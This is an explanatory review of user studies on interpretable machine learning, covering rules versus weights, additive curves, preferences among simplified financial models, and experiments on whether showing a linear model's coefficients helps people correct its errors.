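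Both measures are reasonable. An anchor applies only to cases that meet its conditions, so people can easily tell when it doesn't help. LIME weights come with no such conditions, and people may apply them to cases they weren't meant for. The anchor's clear limits are useful where a confident mistake could do serious harm, as it might in a hospital. But a rule that covers a quarter of the cases is less useful to someone who has to answer every time. If the students had guessed whenever they said "I don't know", and those guesses had been right half the time, they would have done better with rules in two of the comparisons and with weights in the other two.

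In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal did require an answer every time. They tested 32 undergraduates on film reviews and on the same kind of income data, first without explanations and then with them. They made sure the black box was wrong in half of the cases, so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. On the income data, LIME weights raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

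The experiment was too small to show that weights work better than rules, although it is often read that way. Each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. The gap between LIME and anchors is about 6 points, with a margin of roughly 12, so anchors could easily be as good as LIME. On the film reviews, neither form helped noticeably (1.0 point for LIME and 1.7 for anchors).

The two tasks also differed in whether people could see the explanations. In forward simulation, the students studied 16 explained examples and then had to predict new cases without looking back at them, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual task, the explanation stayed next to the case. LIME raised accuracy by 5.7 points in forward simulation and 5.3 in the counterfactual task, while anchors raised it by 0.9 and 5.7 points. None of these gains was significant, but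 the pattern is what the wine and mushroom experiment would lead us to expect if rules lose most of their benefit when people have to remember them.

A review from the counterfactual task shows another weakness of rules that cover only part of the data. The black box had rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and the students had no information about the new prediction. LIME did no better, giving small weights to five words although the changes to the review were enough to turn the prediction negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right across all the methods tested.

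Trees did so well in the 2019 study, even though the data suited logistic regression, probably in part because the logistic model required more arithmetic. People using the logistic worksheet had to do every multiplication, whereas participants in the wine and mushroom experiment could look at bars instead. In that experiment, the tree had an advantage only for mushrooms, and only when participants could see the tree.

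These results suggest a short tree for someone who will have the model in front of them for each decision, and a few weights for someone who needs to remember roughly how it works. But the advice about memory is based mainly on one experiment, and on explanations of a black box rather than models that people could read in full.

The choice between rules and weights also depends on the patterns in the data. In the loan tree, debt matters only for people who earn at least 40 thousand. A weighted sum gives debt the same weight for everyone, so it can't reproduce that tree. A tree can represent this kind of exception, but it needs many branches to approximate a gradual trend.

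### Curves as a third form

An additive model's curves can follow gradual trends that aren't straight lines, but in the basic form, the curve for one input can't depend on another input. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) addresses this by giving an input several curves and a simple rule for choosing between them.

The main example is a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while days off have one broad peak around midday. A basic additive model averages these patterns into one curve for the effect of the hour. The new model has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on a working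 day and raises it by 134 on a day off.

Reading the effect of a change in the hour can be harder than this, because the hour also determines which curve applies to other inputs. Temperature, for example, has one curve up to 6 am and another from 7 am. A dotted line between those hours on the graph marks a jump in the prediction that the hour's own curve doesn't include. In this model the jump is between 36 and 334 rentals, so a reader who moves the hour from 6 to 7 can tell that the true change is greater than the curve shows, but not exactly how much greater.

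The usual alternative is to keep the single curves and add a separate term for each important pair of inputs. A reader sees each term as a heatmap, a grid in which colour shows how much a combination of values adds to or subtracts from the prediction. In the bike example, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven heatmaps, and a reader has to combine all eight to find out what happens between 8 and 10 am.

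The researchers compared the two displays in an online study of 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning and data analysis. Everyone answered two multiple-choice questions about the bike model with each display. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. Most of the difference came from a question about how much time must pass to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. Ten people got it right with the curves and three with the heatmaps, compared with 17 and 14 on the other question. The 13 more experienced participants scored 65% with the curves and 31% with the heatmaps, so unfamiliarity with heatmaps is probably not the main reason for the gap.

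The order of the tasks may explain part of the difference. Everyone used the conditional curves first, after instructions and five practice questions on a simpler, artificial model, on which they scored 83%. The heatmaps came last, without a warm-up. Two questions are also very few for judging a display. The study gives some reason to prefer conditional curves to heatmaps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and 54% is not a high score for people who had just practised.

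Nobody in the study used a tree, a table of weights or a basic additive model, so it doesn't show how curves compare with the other forms. It does show that better predictions can require more reading. On new data, the basic additive model had a typical error of about 100 rentals an hour. Letting the curves depend on one condition reduced the error to 74, two conditions to 62, and three to 57. The model with heatmaps had an error of 55. With three conditions, however, the hour alone had eight curves, which the researchers consider too many to read at a glance.

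## Do people prefer and trust the models they understand best?

People may prefer a model because it looks clear, because its content sounds plausible, or because they understand it well, and these don't always go together. Showing people a few models and asking which one they like takes less time and money than testing their comprehension, but they may not choose the one they understand best.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, they describe a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply correctly but implausible. How clear a model seems is a third property, because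 people can find a model easy and still get its predictions wrong.

### Four versions of a financial model

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, asked people in finance and AI research about four ways of writing the same model. They started from an equation that multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power:

score = c × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × xₙ^βₙ

The logistic formula then converts the score into a probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum with the powers as weights, so the equation is closely related to the linear model. If c is positive, the predicted risk rises as an input with a positive power increases. An input with a power near 0 has little effect on the prediction.

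The equation for loan defaults had 42 inputs. The researchers dropped the inputs with powers closest to 0 and wrote the remaining equation in four forms. A version for online fraud had four inputs left: the number of users sharing an internet address, the number sharing a device, the customer's sex and the value of the purchase.

- Pruned equation: address count^0.56 × device count^0.27 × sex^0.01 × purchase value^−0.01.
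- Directional rule: predict fraud when the address count is high, the device count is high, the sex indicator is 1 and the purchase value is low.
- Scorecard: add 5 points for a high address count, 2 for a high device count, 1 if the sex indicator is 1 and 1 for a low purchase value. Flag the purchase at 8 points or more.
- Tally: flag the purchase if all four conditions hold.

Simplifying the equation into a scorecard and then a tally changes what the model does. In the equation, the power for the address count is 56 times the power for sex. On the scorecard, where every condition gets at least one point, the ratio is 5 to 1. In the tally, the two conditions count equally, and customers of one sex can never be flagged.

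Lumadjeng and colleagues analysed the answers of 34 of the survey's 36 respondents. Of these, 14 had a background in finance or risk and 20 were AI researchers. Respondents saw all four forms for both loans and fraud, with no information about accuracy. They rated how easy each form was to understand and chose the one they would prefer to use in practice.

Between 92% and 100% of answers were correct when respondents had to say how a given condition affected the prediction. They also rated all three simplified forms as easier than the pruned equation. Their preferences, however, depended on their profession:

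| Background | Pruned equation | Directional rule | Scorecard or tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance or risk | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| AI research | 10% | 18% | 72% |

Scorecards and tallies were two of the four options, so random choices would have favored one of them half the time. This makes the AI researchers' 72% less striking than it looks. The finance group's 57% for a single form is further from chance, but it amounts to only about 16 choices by 14 people. That preference is also a little surprising, since lenders already use scorecards.

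Differences in comprehension, as the survey measured it, can't explain these preferences. But the questions were easy. Someone who reads "predict fraud when the purchase value is low" can say how purchase value affects the prediction just by repeating the sentence. Participants didn't have to work out what the model would predict for a given case (forward simulation), and they couldn't have done so with the directional rule, because it doesn't define "high" or explain how to combine the conditions.

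Respondents also didn't know how much accuracy each form lost. The table below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks rare cases, such as defaults, above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of rare cases in the data.

| Data | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned equation | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
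|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Online fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Dropping inputs barely reduced accuracy, even when the loan equation shrank from 42 inputs to about seven. Ignoring the sizes of the powers, as the directional rule does, reduced accuracy a lot for loans but only a little elsewhere. Replacing numbers with yes-or-no conditions usually reduced accuracy the most, and the AI researchers tended to choose forms that did this.

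This doesn't mean that scorecards in general are poor models. Lumadjeng and colleagues split each numerical input at its median instead of looking for better cut-offs, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the split. An algorithm that learns a scorecard directly from data would probably do better.

### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

Rule-learning algorithms usually favour short rules, and their designers often assume that users do too. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this assumption with rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and quality of life in cities. They paired short rules with longer ones that covered about as many cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

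The researchers recruited participants through the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower and asked them to judge, on a five-step scale, which rule in each pair seemed more plausible. They told them not to worry about checking whether the rules were true. The table shows how preference varied with rule length, measured by Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means people leaned towards the longer rule.

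| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

The results for mushrooms and cities were statistically significant, and people didn't favour shorter rules on any subject. The mushroom result is the largest but comes from only ten pairs, so a few odd rules could have influenced it heavily.

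Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest several biases that could make long rules attractive. One is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of participants chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the answer resemble Linda more, and extra conditions might likewise make a rule resemble people's idea of a poisonous mushroom. Unlike choosing the longer description of Linda, though, preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because adding a condition limits the cases a rule covers and can make its prediction more reliable.

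People may also misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests will be one or the other, not both. A reader who takes a rule's "and" this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. A second experiment added screening questions in which one rule had conditions that couldn't all be true at once. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). Misreading may therefore explain part of the preference. However, the share of people who failed the screening also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have just been more careful.

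A third experiment also showed participants how many cases each rule covered and how many of those it got right. For example, one rule about films was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is far less certain, with a margin of error of about 13 points compared with 3 for the first. Participants tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films it was based on made no significant difference. This matters especially for long rules, which often fit a small group of cases very well.

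One convincing condition may be enough to make a whole rule seem plausible. When other participants rated how relevant each condition was, the rating of a rule's most relevant condition generally predicted the rule's plausibility better than the average rating of its conditions did. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition. The researchers also suspected that people favour rules with familiar terms, but they found no significant effect when they measured familiarity by links between Wikipedia pages.

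People may also have a good reason to want a longer rule. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like would also want to hear about the tusks, grey skin and big ears. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a model that displayed a weight for every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against.

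Knowledge of the subject may also affect how clear a large model seems. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare trees and rules learned from two datasets, and overall the students found trees more understandable. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students considered larger models more understandable for data on labour agreements, a subject they probably knew something about, but smaller ones more understandable for data on contact lenses, which they probably knew little about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps helped students follow a decision they already partly understood. The students only gave opinions about clarity, so the results don't show that they would have made fewer mistakes with the larger models.

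### Fitting a model to its reader

If people disagree about which model is clearest, a designer could give each person a different one. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) tried this with additive models of bike rentals. The "Rashomon effect" is the observation that many models can predict about equally well while describing the data differently. The researchers prepared 92 such models, each explaining at least 83% of the variation in rentals.

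The models differed in which inputs they left out (the weekday, the wind speed or both), how many heatmaps they had for pairs of inputs (one, two or three), how detailed their curves were, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed could change direction. A curve that can only rise or only fall is simpler to describe, but it can't show that rentals peak on warm days and drop on very hot ones.

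The 108 participants had management experience and played managers at a bike-sharing company. They rated how helpful each of a series of models was for finding business insights. For 53 of them, an algorithm used these ratings to estimate the person's preferences. It mostly picked models with high predicted ratings but sometimes picked one whose rating was uncertain, and it finally assigned a model that matched those preferences. The other 55 got one of the 92 models at random. Everyone then wrote five insights based on their final model.

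Personalisation made no significant difference to the quality of people's insights, which averaged 1.82 out of 6 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones. It also did not significantly change how useful, easy or tiring people found their model. Perceived usefulness, for example, averaged 5.98 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale. Perceived helpfulness came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.053).

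Rosenberger and colleagues still conclude that people have distinct needs, partly because the 53 participants ended up with 44 different models. But if the researchers had handed out the 92 models at random, 53 people would have received about 40 different ones. Better evidence is that individuals were often consistent about a particular setting, such as three heatmaps, with some rating models that had it well and others rating them badly. But this could partly reflect a mix of generous and harsh raters, since someone who likes every model would also rate models with that setting consistently well.

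The experiment is also a weak test of whether personalisation helps understanding. Most insights only described the graphs, such as that rentals were "busiest on Friday and Saturday". People could probably have written that with almost any of the models. Participants never had to predict an output, a task that might have shown a difference between a model they liked and one they got by chance.

### Reading too much into a clear display

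People can read a display correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Of these, 101 saw displays based on a logistic regression with seven inputs, and 99 saw displays based on a decision tree that used three. Both models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. The researchers chose transparent models so that every display would be accurate and any mistake would come from the reader.

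Each person saw four displays, each for a different patient and disease. One was the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of weights. Another was a bar chart of how important each input was overall. A third was a map of how the prediction changed with two inputs while the others stayed fixed. The last was a counterfactual sentence, such as one stating that the patient would have been low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30.

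For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display showed enough to settle only one of them. With the bar chart for the logistic regression, for instance, participants could check whether glucose was the most important input. They couldn't tell whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how much each input mattered but not in which direction.

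| Display | Correct on the statement it could settle | Ease rating compared with the model itself (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | 2.3 points higher |
| Importance chart | 68% | 1.8 points higher |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 1.4 points higher |
| The model itself | 50% | – |

People who saw the whole model did only moderately better than guessing, which had a one-in-three chance of being right. On statements that couldn't be judged from the displays, accuracy was highest with the counterfactual, at 39%. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight answers on average, although it was correct for four. With the importance chart and with the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could judge such a statement were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

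The results of Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the displays that are easiest to understand are also the most misleading. People over-read the map and the importance chart more than the counterfactual, which they found harder to understand. But they found the full model hardest of all and were not significantly better at spotting its limits than those of the map or the chart, so a difficult display doesn't seem to make people cautious.

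Over-reading also means something different when people have the full model, because a complete model determines the prediction for every case and leaves out nothing about its output. The statements about it were impossible to judge for other reasons. One claimed that raising blood pressure and BMI together would lower the predicted risk, which presumably depends on how much each rises. Another claimed that blood pressure had the most impact on a patient's prediction, but a tree's layout doesn't determine what counts as the most impact. The danger of people filling in missing facts is greater when they see only a summary of the model, such as an importance chart.

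### When can a survey replace a test?

Ease ratings can be a reasonable guide to which of several displays people understand better on average. In the disease experiment, the four displays ranked in the same order by ease rating as by score on the statements people could settle. In the alien experiments, difficulty ratings broadly followed response times. In both cases, people rated the displays just after using them to answer questions. Someone who only glances at a model may judge it quite differently.

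Ratings are much worse at identifying which individuals have understood. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compares five ratings of explanations with people's accuracy in forward simulation. The ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but none correlated with accuracy at more than 0.24. At 0.24, a rating accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's ranks on the test. These correlations are averages across groups who saw explanations of differing correctness, and the relationship varied between groups. Ratings also fell more gradually than accuracy as the explanations became less correct, so a survey alone would have made the poor explanations look better than they were.

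A survey is the right way to find out whether people consider a model acceptable. Doctors may refuse to use a rule they think is too short, however well they can apply it, and a comprehension test would not reveal that. But a stated preference is only a prediction of whether they would use the model, and people need to know how accurate each option is to make an informed choice. The AI researchers who chose scorecards might have chosen differently if they had seen how much less accurate the scorecards were.

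Ease ratings are probably good enough for choosing between two layouts of the same model, if the raters have worked with both. If users have to make correct predictions, or must recognise what they can't learn from a display, a designer needs to test those abilities directly. Such tests can be short. Participants in the disease experiment averaged about 13 minutes for the whole session, including eight test statements and all the ratings.

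## What changes when people see a linear model's coefficients?

Designers who show users a linear model's coefficients, or weights, tend to expect that people will follow the model more closely when it is right and notice more easily when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested both expectations in four experiments with 3,800 people. People who saw the coefficients did not reliably follow the model more closely, and in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

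The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so readers can tell the planned comparisons from patterns that turned up afterwards.

### The same predictions in four displays

The participants, US workers on Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for between 2013 and 2015, with help from a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

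Some participants had a model that used only bathrooms and floor area, and others had one that used all eight facts. About half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the rest saw only its predictions. The researchers fitted the two-input model first, then kept its coefficients and starting value fixed while they fitted the other six coefficients. Each model explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, both models predicted the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for the apartments used in the test.

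Everyone therefore saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model differed. This comparison is cleaner than the one between a decision set and a decision list, which also differed in their logic.

People with the two-input model had information about each apartment that the model didn't use. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Such situations are common in practice. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial can hear the defendant's answers to questions, while a simple risk score may use only the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court.

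### Why the model overprices an apartment with three bathrooms

The two-input model calculates a price as follows:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula works well for many ordinary apartments. For a practice apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet, it gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000. The apartment had sold for $849,000.

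The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom and the same floor area, the formula would predict $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the prediction, although they leave less space for the other rooms.

The coefficient is probably so large because apartments with more bathrooms tend to be better in other ways that the model doesn't measure. Lipton raised this difficulty about reading weights one at a time. Adding the number of bedrooms as an input doesn't solve the problem, because a linear model adds the same amount for each bathroom however many bedrooms there are. The eight-input model predicted $1,475,960, which also rounds to $1.5 million.

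The researchers invented this apartment because their data contained no real one for which both models made the same large error. They also used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-input model $1.10 million.

### New York prices

In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four displays and another 252 had no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each estimate, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of these twelve, people with a model first guessed what it would predict (forward simulation), then saw its prediction, then gave their own price. The two odd apartments always came last, so that an obvious mistake by the model would not lower people's trust in it while they priced the ordinary ones.

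The first three columns of figures below are averages for the ten ordinary apartments. The last is the average price people gave the apartment with three bathrooms.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own price and the model's | Error in own price | Price for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
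| Eight inputs, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

People who saw two coefficients were by far the best at predicting the model's output. People who saw eight were the worst, even worse than people who saw none. Eight multiplications are a lot to do for each apartment, and people who saw no coefficients could rely on the predictions they had seen during practice.

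Better anticipation of the model's predictions did not lead people to follow them more closely. The planned comparison was between people who saw a model's two coefficients and people whose model had eight hidden ones. Their predictions were $155,000 and $151,000 away from the model's, respectively, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.5). People with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying it, since the models' errors on these ten apartments averaged about $180,000.

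On a five-point scale, people who saw two coefficients rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher than people who used an eight-input model whose coefficients were hidden. There was no such difference in the prices they gave.

People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Averaged over the two- and eight-input versions, they priced it about $125,000 higher than people who didn't see the coefficients. The latter group didn't do well either. Their average prices were still more than $400,000 above the model's prediction for the same apartment with one bathroom.

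For the real apartment with two bathrooms, the four groups' prices were about equally far from the model's prediction (p = 0.379), but people who saw coefficients were further from the actual sale price (p < 0.001). Both results can be true because the distance from the model ignores direction. A price $200,000 above the prediction counts the same as one $200,000 below it, although only the lower price corrects the model's overestimate. Presumably more people who saw coefficients went above the prediction. People with no model were the most accurate on this apartment.

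### The same test at ordinary prices

New York's prices are so high that participants from elsewhere may have had little idea what was reasonable. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new people and divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical US prices. This time they predicted that people who saw the coefficients would correct the model's predictions for the odd apartments less.

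The main results were the same. People who saw two coefficients were off by $12,000 on average when they guessed the model's predictions, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. They again followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its coefficients (p = 0.626). The model now priced the three-bathroom apartment at about $150,000. With two inputs, people who saw the coefficients priced it at $146,000, and people who didn't priced it at $132,000. With eight inputs, the prices were $136,000 and $122,000. The average gap of $14,000 was again statistically significant (p < 0.001). It was about 9% of the model's price, compared with about 8% at New York prices.

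The small difference in stated confidence did not recur, so it may have been a chance finding.

### Asking for an estimate first

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the procedure to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. People must make that first estimate without the model's influence.

In a pilot study, people priced one apartment, saw the model and its prediction, revised their price, and went on to the next. Those who saw two coefficients soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were using them in their own estimates. Learning the coefficients this way is a benefit of a short, visible model,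 at least for ordinary apartments, but it made the first estimates useless for comparing the groups. In the full experiment, people therefore priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed data from 999. One group saw the eight-input model's predictions labelled "Human Expert". The average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups with visible coefficients, 0.55 with the hidden two-input model, 0.60 with the hidden eight-input model and 0.61 with the "Human Expert" label. The planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was not significant (p = 0.205), and labelling the model as an expert made no significant difference.

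However, when the researchers pooled the two visible groups and the two hidden ones, people with visible coefficients gave the model about 0.065 more weight (p = 0.0013). Someone whose first estimate was $200,000 from the prediction would therefore move about $13,000 further towards it. This is the best evidence in the four experiments that showing coefficients increases reliance, but in the pooled results of the first experiment, people with visible coefficients ended up about $12,000 further from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Both differences are about 1% of the average price, and neither comparison tested a registered hypothesis. Visible coefficients therefore seem to have little consistent effect on how closely people follow the model in ordinary cases.

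The result for the unusual apartments changed more. People who saw coefficients were no longer significantly worse at correcting the model for either the apartment with two bathrooms (p = 0.337) or the one with three (p = 0.847).

### Warning people about unusual apartments

The researchers suspected that people who saw coefficients had failed to notice how odd the apartments were. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by showing half of the 800 participants a red warning above each odd apartment. The warning said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked participants to take this into account. Everyone had the two-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and nobody had to guess its predictions.

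The two odd apartments each had three bathrooms, one in 726 square feet and the other in only 350. For the smaller one, the formula gives $1,050,000 + $350,000 − $260,000 = $1,140,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.1 million. The table shows the average prices people gave.

| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
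| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw coefficients priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for each). With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996) and fell to about $50,000 for the smaller one (p = 0.101).

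The evidence that the warning closed the gap is stronger for the larger apartment. Judging by the reported test statistics, each gap has a standard error of about $30,000, so chance would not easily produce the larger apartment's fall from $110,000 to nothing. The smaller apartment's fall from $110,000 to $50,000 could well be chance, and some disadvantage from visible coefficients may have remained there.

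The warning also lowered the prices given by people who could not see the coefficients, by $50,000 and $80,000. Presumably many of them had also overlooked the odd layout or had not known how much weight to give it.

### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer corrections. One is that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The researchers call this information overload and distinguish it from the strain of holding several things in memory at once.

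The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, people chose their price with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw two coefficients could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. Those with hidden coefficients tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the prediction would take the strange layout into account, so they had a lower and more sensible number in front of them when they chose a price.

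The experiments differ in which of these two influences could operate:

| Experiment | People's own earlier figure on the screen | Warning | Did people with visible coefficients correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Guess of the model's prediction | No | Yes |
| Third | Own first price | No | No significant difference |
| Fourth | None | No | Yes |
| Fourth | None | Yes | No significant difference |

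The third experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because having people name a price first removed both influences. They looked at each apartment before any coefficients could distract them, and the figure on the screen was their own price.

In the fourth experiment, people without a warning had no earlier guess on the screen, yet seeing the coefficients still raised the price they gave for the larger apartment by $110,000, compared with $120,000 for the same two displays in the first experiment. The effect therefore doesn't require people to anchor on their own guess of the model's prediction, and such anchoring may add little to it. Everyone still saw the model's prediction, which probably anchored all the groups.

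The evidence for overload is less complete. The researchers reanalyzed the first two experiments and found that people with eight visible coefficients, who had the most to read, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed it least on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors. These results fit overload, but the same people priced the three-bathroom apartment lower than people with two visible coefficients did, by $100,000 in the first experiment. If seeing more numbers made people less likely to notice that an apartment was odd, their price should have been higher. Perhaps they distrusted the model in general. Its coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative, and the researchers suggest that some people took this for a mistake.

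A third explanation is that a visible calculation makes a price look justified. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each may notice the bathrooms and still conclude that they are worth $1,050,000. The loan officer in the earlier example made a similar mistake by treating correct arithmetic as a reason to refuse the loan. The warning would counter this as well, because telling people to consider the layout implied that the model hadn't. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how people reasoned. Asking people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would have helped separate this explanation from overload, since overloaded people should often get the number wrong and people persuaded by the calculation should get it right.

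### How far the results extend

The experiments had thousands of participants but used only three unusual apartments, two of them invented. Each had one bedroom and too many bathrooms, and the model overpriced all three because of the same coefficient. Nobody had to correct a price that was too low, or an error caused by something missing from the display, such as a leaking roof. More participants would make the result for these apartments more certain, but wouldn't show how people respond to other kinds of model error.

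The participants were also lay people paid a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy. An estate agent who values apartments every day would probably notice a third bathroom without a warning. The researchers say the results might differ with experts, other tasks, or other models such as trees or rule lists.

No one seems to have repeated the experiments directly, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code. *(De)Noise* (2024) reused the New York apartments, but to study how decision aids affect disagreement among people's estimates.

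The closest thing to a replication is *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020). The researchers showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model in each pair would be more accurate. They had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. Participants saw bar charts of each model's most important inputs. Some charts showed the weights of linear models, some showed a black box's estimated dependence on each input, and some were random.

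The number of inputs on the chart, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on people's choices. Weights from ridge regression, a type of linear model, led to 55% correct choices on data in which every input had a value and 47% on a sparser version, below the 60% for random bars. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with random bars relied on the errors shown next to the models, which pointed to the right answer in six of ten pairs. If so, the real weights may have distracted people from the errors, which were more useful, as the coefficients may have distracted people from the bathrooms.

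This experiment doesn't confirm or refute the apartment results, because participants didn't have to anticipate or correct a prediction. But which pair people were judging affected their success more than almost anything else the researchers varied, so results from only three odd apartments may not generalise.

*Comparables XAI* (2026) looked at how people talk about linear models. Participants estimated house prices, or in other versions salaries or energy use, with the help of similar cases. Less technical participants struggled to make sense of linear factors shown alongside the cases. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a bike-rental experiment in which showing people an additive model's curves made no significant difference to their errors.

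### The researchers' case for showing coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't conclude that designers should hide their models. They found the bathroom problem by reading the coefficients. They could see that each bathroom added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price regardless of its other features, so they knew how to construct apartments that the model would overprice. With a black box, they would have had to search for such cases by trial and error.

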